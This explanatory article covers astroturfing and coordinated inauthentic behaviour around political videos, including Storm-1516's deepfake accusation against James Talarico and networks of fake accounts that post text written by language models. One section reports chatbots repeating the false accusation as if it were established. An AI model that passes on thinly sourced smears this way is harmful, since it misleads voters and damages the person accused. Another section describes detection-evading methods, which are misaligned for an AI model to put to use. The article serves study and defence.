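# Astroturfing and coordinated inauthentic behaviour around political videos, and disputes over whether a video is AI-generated

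## What astroturfing and coordinated inauthentic behaviour are

Astroturfing is organised activity that imitates spontaneous support or anger from ordinary people. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour, or CIB, means accounts working together while misleading others about who they are or who runs them. On social media the two often occur together, because one small team can run hundreds of accounts. Political videos suit this method because the accounts can post a clip, praise it in the comments and share it until it seems to have become popular on its own. Now that software can generate convincing footage, people also argue about whether such clips are real. A public statement that a video is or is not AI-generated is an authenticity claim, and it may be right or wrong regardless of who is spreading the video.

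### Where the terms come from

AstroTurf is a brand of artificial grass, and a "grassroots" movement is one that ordinary people start themselves. Lloyd Bentsen, a US senator from Texas, contrasted the two in 1985, after his office received a large volume of cards and letters promoting the insurance industry's interests. He called it "generated mail" and said, "A fellow from Texas can tell the difference between grass roots and AstroTurf." In the Congressional Record (1994), Senator Carl Levin describes "rent-a-firestorm" campaigns by paid professionals, also known as astroturf lobbying. Levin was defending a lobbying disclosure bill, and stressed that it did not require ordinary citizens to register.

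The term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" comes from Facebook. On 31 July 2018 the company removed eight Pages, 17 profiles and seven Instagram accounts, its head of cybersecurity policy, Nathaniel Gleicher, reported in *Removing Bad Actors on Facebook* (2018). The company did not yet know who had created them. Facebook (2018) explained that it objected to networks of accounts that "mislead others about who they are, or what they're doing".

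Facebook's rule against coordinated inauthentic behaviour was new because it could be applied without identifying who was responsible. *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* (François and douek, 2021) traces the rule to Facebook's response to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll farm" that used fake accounts around the 2016 US election. In April 2018 Facebook removed a batch of the agency's Pages solely because the agency controlled them. By December the emphasis had moved to conduct, and Gleicher (2018) presented a video explaining the new term and how it differed from "fake news". Facebook had considered the term "coordinated inauthentic activity" but rejected it because of its acronym, CIA (François and douek, 2021).

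The definition has changed several times since. The change log of Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, the rule that now covers Facebook and Instagram, includes an early version in which several accounts or Pages worked together and fake accounts were central. A later version added that the operators must primarily seek to manipulate public debate. The current one drops that condition and reserves the term for "particularly sophisticated" deception in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. Earlier versions of the wider rule also named deception about the popularity of content, which is central to astroturfing, but the current list names only deception about the identity or origin of an audience or entity. Takedowns from different years were therefore made under slightly different definitions.

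### A judgement about behaviour

A finding of coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB) concerns the accounts involved, regardless of whether what they post is true. In an August threat report, Meta (2026) describes a network that promoted authentic Reuters and Politico articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential representative, to Americans. It also planted favourable coverage on pay-to-play news sites and ran surveys to measure whether Americans viewed Dmitriev positively. Meta attributes the campaign to a Russian PR firm and to ANO Dialog, a state-linked organisation founded by the Moscow city government. Meta removed the network because it used false identities in its promotion.

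A retired teacher who believes a riot clip captioned with the wrong city and shares it under her own name spreads a falsehood, but she is not taking part in CIB. Nor are a thousand neighbours who make the same mistake independently. A fact-checker can correct them, but there is no hidden operator among them to expose. An operation may still have planted the clip. *Disinformation as Collaborative Work* studies this mixture of planned operations with the "emergent, organic behaviors of an online crowd". The same video can pass from fake accounts to sincere ones within an hour, so the CIB label applies to accounts, not to videos.

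Astroturfing and CIB also do not always occur together. In 2018 New Orleans fined the power company Entergy $5 million after paid actors posed as supporters of its planned power plant at council meetings. This was astroturfing without fake accounts. Meta, meanwhile, found a Russian network that had invented a think tank, the "International Burke Institute", with fictitious scholars and an index of national sovereignty. The network was mainly faking expertise rather than support from ordinary people.

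### The boundary with honest coordination

Genuine supporters also coordinate their posts. A union asks its members to post a strike video at noon, a fan group agrees on a hashtag, or a campaign sends its volunteers a clip with a suggested caption. From outside, this looks much like an influence operation, because many accounts post the same footage and words within minutes. A co-action network, a graph that links accounts which did the same thing, will connect the volunteers as readily as it connects a troll farm. The volunteers differ in that they are real people who hold the view they are posting and do not hide whom they are working with. US advocacy groups such as FreedomWorks and Americans for Prosperity argue that wholly spontaneous movements are a myth, since supporters always need somebody to organise them. They have a fair point about the need for organisers, but it is a poor reason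 to conceal who the organisers are.

The difficult cases involve real people and a partly hidden organiser. In September 2020, Twitter and Facebook acted against accounts tied to Turning Point Action, an affiliate of the conservative youth organisation Turning Point USA. McGregor (2020) recounts in *What Even Is ‘Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior’ on Platforms?* that The Washington Post had revealed the group was leading a broad effort to post comments and replies under news stories, most of them casting doubt on the electoral process or playing down Covid-19. According to press accounts, paid young conservatives in Arizona, some of them minors, posted from their own or fake accounts without disclosing their connection to the group. They may well have believed what they wrote, but readers could not tell that the comments were part of one organised effort.

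In 2020, teenagers and fans of Korean pop music reserved seats at a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa that they did not intend to fill. Slate's *What is coordinated inauthentic behavior on social media?* (2020), an essay by the legal scholar evelyn douek, opens by asking whether the empty seats were the result of coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB). The prank was coordinated, and it gave a false impression of demand. Few people would class it with a Russian troll farm, but the definition of CIB does not clearly exclude it. The Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* (2020) quotes the essay's view that deciding such cases is "far from a value-free judgment call", because coordination and authenticity are both matters of degree.

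Platforms decide for themselves what counts as coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB), and they have explained it badly. *Hoodwinked* (2020), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, called Facebook's policy "somewhat cloaked in mystery". That same month Gleicher (2020), in *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, promised examples from the grey areas between acceptable and deceptive conduct. François and douek looked for the next instalment a year later and found none. They also found that companies praised together for fighting CIB were doing different things. Twitter's public archive included only operations that it could reliably tie to a state. Google had never published a precise definition, and TikTok had borrowed Facebook's term without defining it. By the end of August 2021 Facebook had disclosed 157 campaigns, Google 65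 and Twitter 38, but these figures reflect the companies' definitions at least as much as the amount of manipulation on each service.

In 2021, Robertson reported in *Facebook will treat coordinated rule breakers using real accounts like troll farms* that Facebook was extending its methods against troll farms to campaigns that involved no impersonation.

Some scholars would give up the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour". Thiele and colleagues argue in *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation* that it conflates inauthenticity with the intent to manipulate, and they would define the problem by intent. Fabio Giglietto's research notes, *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, describe Hurcombe's sharper complaint that the phrase lets Meta shift responsibility away from its own design and from verified hyperpartisan accounts. The notes also cite work by Graham which finds that "botting"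 is often a form of participatory culture. Intent is the better target in principle, but it is much harder to observe than a false name. The false-identity test works tolerably well in practice, since most of the accounts in published takedowns used invented identities, though it works least well on real people who are paid or follow a script.

### Who runs the operations

The operators are states, domestic political actors and businesses. Facebook's *Threat Report* (2021) found all three among the more than 150 covert operations the company had removed since 2017.

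State operations are the best known. Meta has so far counted the most networks from Russia (53), followed by Iran (41) and China (14), though it can only count those its investigators have found. One Iranian network that it removed in 2026 posed as American activists, students and graphic designers, and about 79,400 accounts followed its Instagram pages. Its operators proposed collaborations to politicians and news outlets, but nobody accepted, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). Some networks come from democracies. Facebook's *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) links one that targeted the Central African Republic and Mali to individuals associated with the French military.

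Much of the activity is domestic. At least 12 of the 17 networks in that December report targeted audiences in their own countries. One in Ukraine had links to people associated with the European Solidarity party. Facebook conceded that such campaigns blur the line between healthy debate and manipulation, and asked for a wider public discussion of what should be allowed in political advocacy.

Some businesses run these campaigns for clients. The December report ties a Brazilian network that boosted mayoral candidates in three towns to a public relations firm. In 2026 Meta removed 215 Facebook and 1,044 Instagram accounts belonging to an Israel-based operation that probably worked for several clients, with audiences from Togo to Australia. Other businesses have no client and run political pages for the advertising income. The groups overlap, as the partnership between ANO Dialog and a PR firm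 shows, so identifying who wrote the posts may not reveal who paid for them.

### Actor, behaviour, content

Investigators commonly describe an operation by its actor, behaviour and content, three categories that François (2019) set out for regulators and technology companies in *Actors, Behaviors, Content*. The actor is whoever knowingly and covertly runs the campaign. François says anonymity itself is not the problem, because it protects vulnerable speakers and banning it would barely hinder an intelligence service. Behaviour covers the techniques, such as automated accounts and paid engagement, that give a few people the apparent impact of many. Content is what the posts say or show, including manipulated video.

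A 2014 hoax shows why it helps to assess content, behaviour and actor separately. On 11 September, Twitter accounts falsely reported a chemical accident and toxic fumes in St Mary Parish, Louisiana. Videos of the supposed accident and a dedicated website appeared online, and officials and the media received alarming messages. Officials soon recognised the content as false. It later became clear that the accounts had worked together to simulate a local panic, but it took a few more years to confirm that the Internet Research Agency was responsible. Facebook's first CIB case in 2018 followed a different order, with the behaviour established while the actor was still unknown.

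The ABC framework doesn't cover how far a campaign spread or what effect it had. Brookings' *Adding a D to the ABC disinformation framework* proposes distribution as a fourth heading, while the Carnegie Endowment (2020) adds degree and effect. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) applied the three original headings to operations that used AI tools and found more output, mostly of low quality. They needed engagement figures to learn that few real people were responding. Meta found generative AI in every CIB network it described in August 2026, but still caught those networks mainly through behaviour and technical traces.

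### Four kinds of video

The word "fake" does not distinguish between synthetic, staged and miscaptioned political videos. A **synthetic** video has picture or sound that AI generated or altered, so real footage with a cloned voice counts. The Instagram videos in which Burke Institute "analysts" spoke to camera were synthetic, and the analysts did not exist. In a **staged** video, real people act out a false story on camera. Storm-1516, a Russia-linked operation known for false whistleblower videos, has used staged videos. A **miscaptioned** video is a real recording with a false account of when, where or what it shows. A **genuine** video records the event it claims to record, without material alteration, though the choice of clip may still be unfair.

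Only one of these categories depends on AI, and the use of AI is an imperfect guide to whether a video deceives people. For example, satire labelled as synthetic need not fool anyone, and a staged confession made without AI can fool many people.

The two questions that matter in a dispute over whether AI made a video are what the video is and what someone claims about it. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

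| | Someone claims it is AI | Someone claims it is not AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Genuine video** | False claim: a minister filmed taking cash calls the recording a deepfake. | True claim: a bystander produces the original file after commenters call her protest footage AI. |
| **Synthetic video** | True claim: a candidate shows that AI generated a clip of him withdrawing from the race. | False claim: a page that posted a generated border riot insists a local resident filmed it. |

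The liar's dividend, the benefit a person gains by calling true evidence fake, arises in the minister's cell. But a false claim need not be a lie, since many people sincerely mistake compression artefacts for signs of AI or a generated clip for a real one. The table shows only whether a claim is true, not whether the person making it is sincere or who is repeating it. Fake accounts can push any of the four claims, including the true ones.

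The table has no cell for staged or miscaptioned videos. If someone films an actor playing a whistleblower, it is correct to say the video is not AI-generated, but the whistleblower's story is still false.

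## How fabricated political videos are made and put into circulation

Researchers first noticed Storm-1516 because of staged whistleblower videos. In late 2023, new YouTube channels posted clips of people who claimed inside knowledge of corruption in Ukraine. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, who track online propaganda at Clemson University, saw that the clips shared a look and a script, and that the same accounts repeatedly promoted them. Microsoft named the activity Storm-1516 in April 2024, using its "Storm" prefix for emerging state-linked groups. The company has since renamed it Neva Flood because it now judges that a Russian state actor is responsible, but the older name remains in common use. This history comes from YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026), an activist outlet's summary of other people's research.

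VIGINUM, the French state agency that monitors foreign digital interference, analysed 77 Storm-1516 operations up to 5 March 2025. YAC News reports that 35 of them attacked the Ukrainian leadership and roughly 20 concerned European or American elections. VIGINUM thinks the main purpose is to discredit the Ukrainian government, most likely so that Western countries stop their aid. Output seems to have grown since. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* reports that Microsoft recorded more than 1,000 artificially generated videos made for the network in the first three months of 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one operation can use many videos.

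### From invention to repetition

Narrative laundering means passing an invented story through intermediaries until its origin is hidden and real people repeat it. YAC News reports that VIGINUM found three stages in Storm-1516's operations. First, a throwaway account or a paid stranger posing as a witness posts the fake. Websites that look like news outlets then republish it as a report. Finally, Russian state media, Russian embassies and other Russian networks spread it to a wider audience.

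The first step is inventing a story, which Linvill says the operation attaches to narratives that already circulate among Americans. "It is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever," he said in NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), but a story can reinforce what people already believe. The stories usually make a candidate look degenerate, corrupt or incapable. Investigators infer this planning from the finished videos, but they have somewhat better evidence about how the videos are produced. NBC News reported that the video team probably works from an office in St Petersburg, and Linvill's team found that the operation has repeatedly hired West African migrants living in the city as actors.

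An actor playing a witness gives an invented story a source and gives viewers someone to sympathise with. The witness offers only his word and his face, so reporters have less to check than in a forged document, which has letterheads and dates. According to Linvill, a hallmark of Storm-1516 is filming a real actor and then using AI to swap in another face.

A new account in the witness's name can then post the video as though he had decided to speak out. The account has few followers, so almost nobody sees the first post. Its purpose is to let later accounts point to it and claim they found the testimony, so that their readers see an apparent victim as the source instead of a propaganda team.

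Imitation news sites make the testimony look like reporting. Many of Storm-1516's stories appear on CopyCop, a network of fake news sites run by John Mark Dougan, a former US police officer. The Foundation to Battle Injustice, a supposed human rights group, has repeatedly republished the videos. Its founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin, also ran the Internet Research Agency. Researchers track Storm-1516 separately from CopyCop and from Matryoshka, the Russia-linked bot network that puts real news outlets' logos on its videos. Alliance4Europe's *Still marching on(line)*, a study of operations against Moldova's elections, describes sites filled with mass-generated AI articles. The filler is useful because a site with nothing but one sensational story looks suspicious.

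Influencers bring the material to an audience. Some of the accounts that Alliance4Europe identified belong to real pro-Russian influencers, and others to invented journalists. Fan accounts for famous political figures, including Ivanka Trump, also spread the material to millions of followers. Linvill compares the paid influencers to those who advertise shoes, because they belong to the audience they address and know what it wants to hear.

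In the last step, people with no part in the operation repeat the fabrication. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that US Vice President JD Vance repeated one of the network's fabrications. The same investigation covered a fake BBC report that connected Ukraine's President Volodymyr Zelenskyy with a stolen Cézanne painting. According to EDMO's *Storm-1516, the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate*, Western politicians have relaunched such stories "unwittingly or opportunistically". Outsiders can usually only guess whether a politician who repeated a story believed it.

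### The Talarico videos

James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate in Texas in 2026, taught English and language arts at Rhodes Middle School in San Antonio from 2011 to 2013. On 20 October, the day after early voting opened in Texas, an X account in the name of Zyon Lewis posted two videos in which a young man claimed to be a former pupil and accused Talarico of sexually assaulting him in 2012. The accusation was false, but Talarico had taught a boy called Zyon Lewis, so anyone who checked the teaching job and the pupil's name would have found both correct.

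The account was created in September and had few followers. According to NPR, its profile listed the United States as its location, and X had publicly flagged that it might be using a proxy, which can disguise a user's location. PolitiFact's fact-check, which Ravitch (2026) reposted in *Politifact Rates Video Attacking Talarico as a Pedophile to be AI Fake*, cites the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard as saying the account was registered from Romania. Both can be right, because an account's profile location can differ from where it was registered, but neither is strong evidence of where the operators were.

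Fifteen accounts publicly shared the post immediately, and Linvill judged from their behaviour that they were bots. About 12 hours later, three X accounts with large followings posted one of the videos themselves. Researchers recognised all three from earlier Storm-1516 stories. One had advertised for paid partnerships on X, which makes payment plausible but does not show it, and the owners may simply have liked the story. Other accounts then shared the large accounts' posts in replies to politicians and journalists, who were best able to spread the story further. NPR's reconstruction includes no imitation news site, so the story seems to have gone straight from the false witness to the influencers.

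One of the two videos drew roughly 857,000 views within 24 hours, according to Alethea, a company that investigates online threats. The figure counts views, not people, and doesn't show how many viewers were Texans or believed the video. By late on 21 October, X had suspended the original account and one of the three large ones, and the other two had taken their posts down. Copies were still online on 27 October, some with hundreds of shares, according to an Associated Press story that MPR News carried as *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). Some of the people who shared them later presumably believed the video was real. Laundering succeeds at this stage, but it is also the stage of the Talarico case with the least published evidence.

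The fact-checking organisation Lead Stories telephoned the real Zyon Lewis on 21 October for its *Fact Check* (2026). "I've looked at it, and it's not me," he said, and called the video "very bad AI". Lead Stories also asked whether Talarico had ever abused him. This question was necessary because an accusation in a fake video can still be true. Lewis answered, "No, not at all. Not even close," and described Talarico as a great teacher who had never behaved oddly towards him or, as far as he had seen, any other pupil.

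Lewis thought someone had taken pictures and posts from his Facebook account. Nobody has shown this directly, but the X account's handle was almost identical to the address of his Facebook page. Lead Stories ran both videos through a detection tool from the company Hive, which rated them 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-generated and classed the voice as generated too. The lip movements did not fully match the sound, and the man's body and the background stayed strangely still. Hany Farid, a specialist in deepfakes, separately judged the video likely to be AI-generated. Lewis's denial is stronger evidence than any of this because it would hold even if the detector were wrong.

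### How investigators connected them to Storm-1516

Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, published its assessment the day after the videos appeared. It had "high confidence" that Storm-1516 had made them and thought them "very likely" to be deepfakes, according to YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026). Graphika was evidently surer of who had made the videos than of how they were made. Clemson University and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue also concluded that Storm-1516 had made them. So did the Gnida Project, which tracks Russian influence operations, according to Sellers (2026) in *Russian Propaganda Operation Hits Talarico with Fake Sex Abuse Video*.

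Linvill's reasons were that the new videos had the hallmarks of earlier ones and that the accounts sharing them had also shared earlier Storm-1516 material. The overlap in accounts is good evidence, because an unrelated prankster would have had trouble recruiting the same promoters within half a day. It isn't proof, because an account that sells its services could take another customer, and an imitator could copy a style that researchers have described in public for years. Linvill told the Associated Press that the videos were "likely" products of the network. Four research groups agreed, but they were all looking at much the same public posts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem.

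Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, provided some further support. After a classified briefing on 21 October, he named Talarico among the candidates whom AI-generated disinformation had targeted, Sellers reports. The intelligence behind his statement is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it goes beyond the researchers' evidence. Russia's embassy did not immediately respond to the Associated Press and has previously denied interfering in US elections.

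DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) sets out the official findings on who directs Storm-1516, which differ in strength. Microsoft calls the operation a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency. The US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank, for directing and subsidising deepfakes about candidates in the 2024 election. It said that Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, paid the think tank to run an AI server and more than 100 fake news websites. VIGINUM says only that these US sanctions could indicate that the think tank is responsible for Storm-1516's content. The British government sanctioned the think tank a year after the US did, for coordinating support for Storm-1516. The evidence about who funded the operation is therefore stronger than the evidence about who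 directs it. YAC News, which is openly hostile to the Republicans, acknowledges that no published evidence shows contact between the operation and Donald Trump's campaign or any Republican body.

### What changed between Walz and Talarico

In October 2024, Storm-1516 spread a very similar accusation against Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota and Democratic candidate for vice president, who had also been a schoolteacher. The supposed victim was again a former student speaking to the camera, and the video again appeared a few weeks before the vote. Linvill said the story in the Talarico version was recycled.

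The main difference is the witness. In 2024 the group used a paid actor from West Africa, Linvill told PolitiFact. In 2026 it generated a video to resemble a particular living man. Generating the footage may save the operation from having to find an actor of the right age and appearance, and it makes the false witness look enough like the real person to pass a quick comparison with his photographs. An actor may still have delivered the accusation on camera, with Lewis's face swapped in, which would make the video both staged and synthetic. Linvill's remark about face-swapping is consistent with this, but the published analyses do not establish whether it happened.

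Using a real man's likeness also gave the operation a new weakness, because Lead Stories could telephone him, and he denied everything within a day.

Other videos from the same fortnight used AI more simply. YAC News reports that fakes about Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Troy Jackson in Maine, both Democratic candidates for the Senate, were genuine local news broadcasts dubbed with new words in synthetic voices. The Brown video included pictures of Haya Akbik, a former intern in his office, who told the Associated Press that the claims it attributed to her were "completely made up". Farid called that video "a fairly low-tech fake". A familiar newscast gives a false story some of the authority it would otherwise need an imitation website to provide, so dubbing can replace that step of the laundering.

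It is harder to find evidence that AI brought the story a bigger audience. One of the Walz videos got millions of views, according to Sellers, while the more popular Talarico video got roughly 857,000 in its first day. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and X removed the Talarico posts quickly. In both years, the videos' reach depended on accounts that already had followers, which generating a face with AI does not provide.

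### Why chatbots repeated the accusation

On the morning after the Talarico videos appeared, NewsGuard asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's chatbot Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. So did AI Overview, the generated summary above Google's search results, which cited pages that did not mention the matter. Google and Microsoft did not reply to NewsGuard's requests for comment. Jessica Brandt, former director of the US intelligence community's Foreign Malign Influence Center, recounts the episode in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

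Brandt attributes the failure largely to a data void, a subject that people are searching for but on which little reliable information exists yet. Lead Stories documented this one on 21 October, when its staff searched Google News and Yahoo News for Talarico's name together with "former student" and "video" and found no matching report from an established news outlet. Newspapers had nothing to report until somebody had checked the accusation, so the only pages that matched the words of the story were the ones spreading it.

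On most political subjects, false pages compete with thousands of reliable ones in search results and seldom rank near the top. In a data void, where reliable pages are missing, they have no competition. Brandt notes that Kremlin propaganda benefited from the same gap in the 2010s, when search engines returned it on subjects that reputable outlets had barely covered. A chatbot connected to the web runs a similar search but writes up the results as an answer. Its fluent paragraph hides the fact that everything comes from unfamiliar accounts, which readers could notice on a page of search results.

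The tools almost certainly found the seeded story through live search. Brandt writes that language models "absorbed" the material, but this can hardly mean training, which takes far longer than a day. The void does not explain everything, since AI Overview's irrelevant citations suggest that it also failed to check its answer against its own sources. NewsGuard's question was also difficult because someone had accused Talarico, although that person was fabricated. A bare "yes" would have been narrowly true but would have misled voters. A good answer would have added that the accusation came from a month-old account and that no news organisation had confirmed it.

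Chatbots do not usually fail in this way. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question asked why Ukraine had bombed Kyiv's Pechersk Lavra monastery, which Russia had shelled that June. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). The most likely reason chatbots did better here than in the Talarico case is that reporters had been covering the monastery attack for weeks by August, so a chatbot that searched for it would find the correction along with the lie.

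Nobody has shown that Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots, and Brandt thinks it may have benefited from them by accident. She still regards chatbots as Russia's newest channel for laundering stories. In 2016 a false persona placed articles on real alternative news sites, in 2020 the operators recruited freelance journalists who did not know whom they were working for, and in 2024 Russian money went to American influencers. Each time, the Russians used sources the audience already trusted, and a chatbot's answer has the same kind of credibility. The evidence does not yet support Brandt's further claim that chatbots helped the story reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. NewsGuard established how the chatbots would answer but not how many voters had asked them, whereas the video itself had hundreds of thousands of recorded views.

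Brandt proposes that chatbots warn users when information on a subject is scarce or thinly sourced, as many search engines already do. In September, both companies had announced safeguards for the midterms, and Microsoft had acknowledged that election information "changes quickly and can be incomplete". A warning would suit this weakness well because the information gap around Talarico was brief. Lead Stories and NewsGuard had published by the end of 21 October, PolitiFact followed a day later, and from then on a search for the accusation could also turn up the real Zyon Lewis's denial.

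## How fake accounts imitate an audience

The apparent bots that first shared the accusation against Talarico added no information to the story. Accounts like these increase a video's counts of views, likes, replies and comments, which people use to guess whether anyone else is interested. A platform's ranking system, the software that chooses which posts each user sees, can use the same counts. An operator who fakes them may therefore make a video look popular and also get the platform to show it to more people.

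### Who or what runs the accounts

The oldest method is to pay people, as the Internet Research Agency did. A person can follow an argument, answer a question and notice when a joke has gone stale, so paid comments are hard to tell from anyone else's. But each comment takes time to write, so the wage bill grows with the number of comments.

Simple automation removes most of the labour of running fake accounts. A script posts prepared text on a schedule, or reposts whatever a chosen account publishes, usually through the platform's application programming interface (API), which lets outside software post, like and follow without anyone opening the app. Scripts are cheap to run, but their posts are repetitive, and a reader who sees the same sentence from six strangers will probably realise that the accounts are automated.

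New accounts look suspicious, so some operators steal or buy old ones. Graphika described this in Spamouflage Dragon, a network that posted political videos in Chinese. Apparently hijacked or repurposed accounts on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter posted the videos, and clusters of fake accounts then shared and commented on them to give the impression of a community. Many of these accounts had Russian, Bengali or English names although they posted in Chinese, perhaps because the names had belonged to earlier owners. The network posted prolifically but got little engagement.

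An operator can also buy engagement from fake accounts. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Latvia, repeatedly buys such engagement to test how well platforms remove it. In a round covering seven platforms, more than 30,000 fake accounts delivered over 100,000 units of engagement, or roughly three each. An account that does so little for any one customer is hard to notice. On average, the platforms removed just over half of the accounts the researchers identified. This was the best result in the series so far, but the centre still found this kind of manipulation cheap and easy to buy.

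### Shared software behind separate accounts

Twitter used to label every tweet with the name of the app that had sent it. Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026) used that label in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* to study the software behind 43 operations that Twitter took down between 2018 and 2021. The accounts had used 3,877 apps. The researchers excluded hobby projects and widely used programs, which left 496 apps through which 8,597 accounts had sent about 21 million tweets. They then grouped apps that had similar names or the same users, and grouped accounts that used the same apps.

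The largest group of apps with similar names was 48 called "erased" followed by a number. Campaigns from Mexico to China used them, and one app, erased40502, appeared in campaigns from ten countries. Nearly all the posts were original, on subjects as different as Serbia's president and religion. The researchers infer that somebody was renting the apps to separate customers as a service, but they could not confirm this because the apps are no longer accessible. Another possibility is that "erased" was only a label for deleted apps, in which case the shared name would not be evidence that they had the same owner.

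The evidence about RoundYearFun, a family of browser games, is firmer because the researchers tested one of the games. Players had complained that the games posted and followed people on their behalf. When the researchers authorised a game to use a test account, it followed three cryptocurrency accounts and liked four cryptocurrency posts without any notification. The games were not political, but an operator could buy likes for a political video in the same way. Those likes would come from real people's accounts, with real histories, without the owners' knowledge.

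Some fake accounts posted through apps whose names imitated legitimate ones. Accounts in a Saudi campaign used "Twitter for I phone 0". Another app copied the name of Tweetbot for iOS but replaced the capital O with the Greek letter omicron, which looks identical. Someone who checked which app a tweet came from might have thought that a person had typed it on a phone.

Pote and colleagues also found operators who tried to look unconnected or ordinary. Twelve accounts from the Internet Research Agency campaign only retweeted, using five different apps, four of which were active during the same hours. They mixed retweets of The Guardian and Time with retweets of fake local papers such as @ChicagoILDaily, so that the fake papers appeared alongside real news outlets. Two larger groups of the agency's accounts both promoted the 2014 chemical hoax in Louisiana but shared no accounts, so Twitter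 could have found one group and missed the other. In Ecuador, 260 accounts that shared a scheduling tool posted about Real Madrid and shopping offers between attacks on a mayor, presumably to seem like people with ordinary interests.

Knowing which apps an account used helps only somewhat in exposing it as fake. The researchers tested this on 26 campaigns for which they also had genuine accounts for comparison. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake account gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The median AUC was 0.56 when they used similarities in what the accounts posted and when, and 0.64 when they added app use. X has since removed the label showing which app a post came from, so outsiders can't repeat the study on current operations.

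### Language models that write in a persona

A language model can write varied comments quickly, whereas paid writers are slow and scripts repeat themselves. Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes a network of at least 400 X accounts that worked this way, mostly in support of Donald Trump's second administration. The title plays on "copypasta", internet slang for text that people copy and paste. The network's operator apparently gave a model one message and had it write a slightly different version for each post.

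Many of the posts opened with a claimed identity, such as "As a conservative" or "I'm a proud Arizona Republican", and then gave an opinion. Posts praising the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, repeatedly used the words "honest" and "transparent" in sentences that otherwise differed. Alethea's detection software easily matches identical posts, but it had more trouble with these variations.

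The accounts posted almost entirely in replies to news outlets, influencers and other outside accounts, often five to 15 minutes after the original post. They didn't need their own followers because the people they wanted to reach were already reading the thread. Over 90 days the network averaged 390 posts a day, or about one per account. Plenty of real enthusiasts post far more than that, so a check for overactive accounts would probably have missed most of the network.

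Most of the accounts were created in batches on the same dates, with profile pictures stolen from real users or taken from stock photography. The accounts posted only on weekdays, roughly from 8 am to 8 pm Eastern time. Some used the hashtag #Trump2021 or called the press secretary Carolyn. One posted what looked like a chatbot's apology for being unable to help. When Alethea's staff gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash a prompt that could break the model's rules, it replied with the same sentence, word for word. Alethea considers the match suggestive but not conclusive. The case for coordination is strong because so many independent oddities support it, but none of them shows who ran the accounts, and Alethea did not name anyone. X suspended at least 70 of the accounts during the investigation.

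The accounts also contradicted one another. In July 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it would not release a "client list" of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A cluster of about 140 accounts then split, with some defending the decision and others attacking Trump and the attorney general, Pam Bondi. One account praised the television presenter Rachel Maddow and later accused her of left-wing propaganda. Alethea thinks the models were following the mood of the online discussion, whereas a human team would have kept to its script. That is a reasonable guess, but telling the model to agree with whichever post it was answering would produce the same contradictions.

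Alethea saw no images or videos in the network's posts. The same method would work just as well in the comments under someone else's video, where readers expect short opinions from strangers.

### Matryoshka's celebrity clips

Matryoshka, a Russia-linked bot network, began targeting the US midterms in September 2026. On 11 and 12 September, at least eight posts appeared on X, each with two videos in which famous Americans seemed to urge people not to vote for Democrats. The supposed speakers included Julia Roberts, Sarah Jessica Parker, Christopher Lloyd and Alyson Hannigan. Antibot4Navalny, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, gave details of these first 16 clips to The Insider, which published them in *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026).

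In most of the clips, the celebrity appeared to say they had "learned something" about the Democrats that was too disturbing to ignore, and could no longer vote for them. The accusations ranged from corruption to using children "for their own purposes". Every clip carried CNN's logo and the hashtag #AllDemocratsAreCriminals, and ended by asking viewers to share it. Some attacked candidates by name, including Roy Cooper in North Carolina and, according to Shalev (2026) in *Russian Operatives Clone Sarah Jessica Parker to Stop Democrats Voting*, Jon Ossoff in Georgia and Talarico in Texas. The clips targeted Talarico a month before videos attacking him appeared from Storm-1516, another Russia-linked operation.

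The footage of the celebrities was real, but Lautman (2026) explains in *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* that the operators manipulated the sound and added the logo. They probably got at least some of the footage from Cameo, a site where celebrities sell short personal messages. In *An old dog with no new tricks*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2026) found the network using Cameo clips in Germany on 1 September, ten days before the American posts. Parker also appeared in that campaign, which targeted Chancellor Friedrich Merz.

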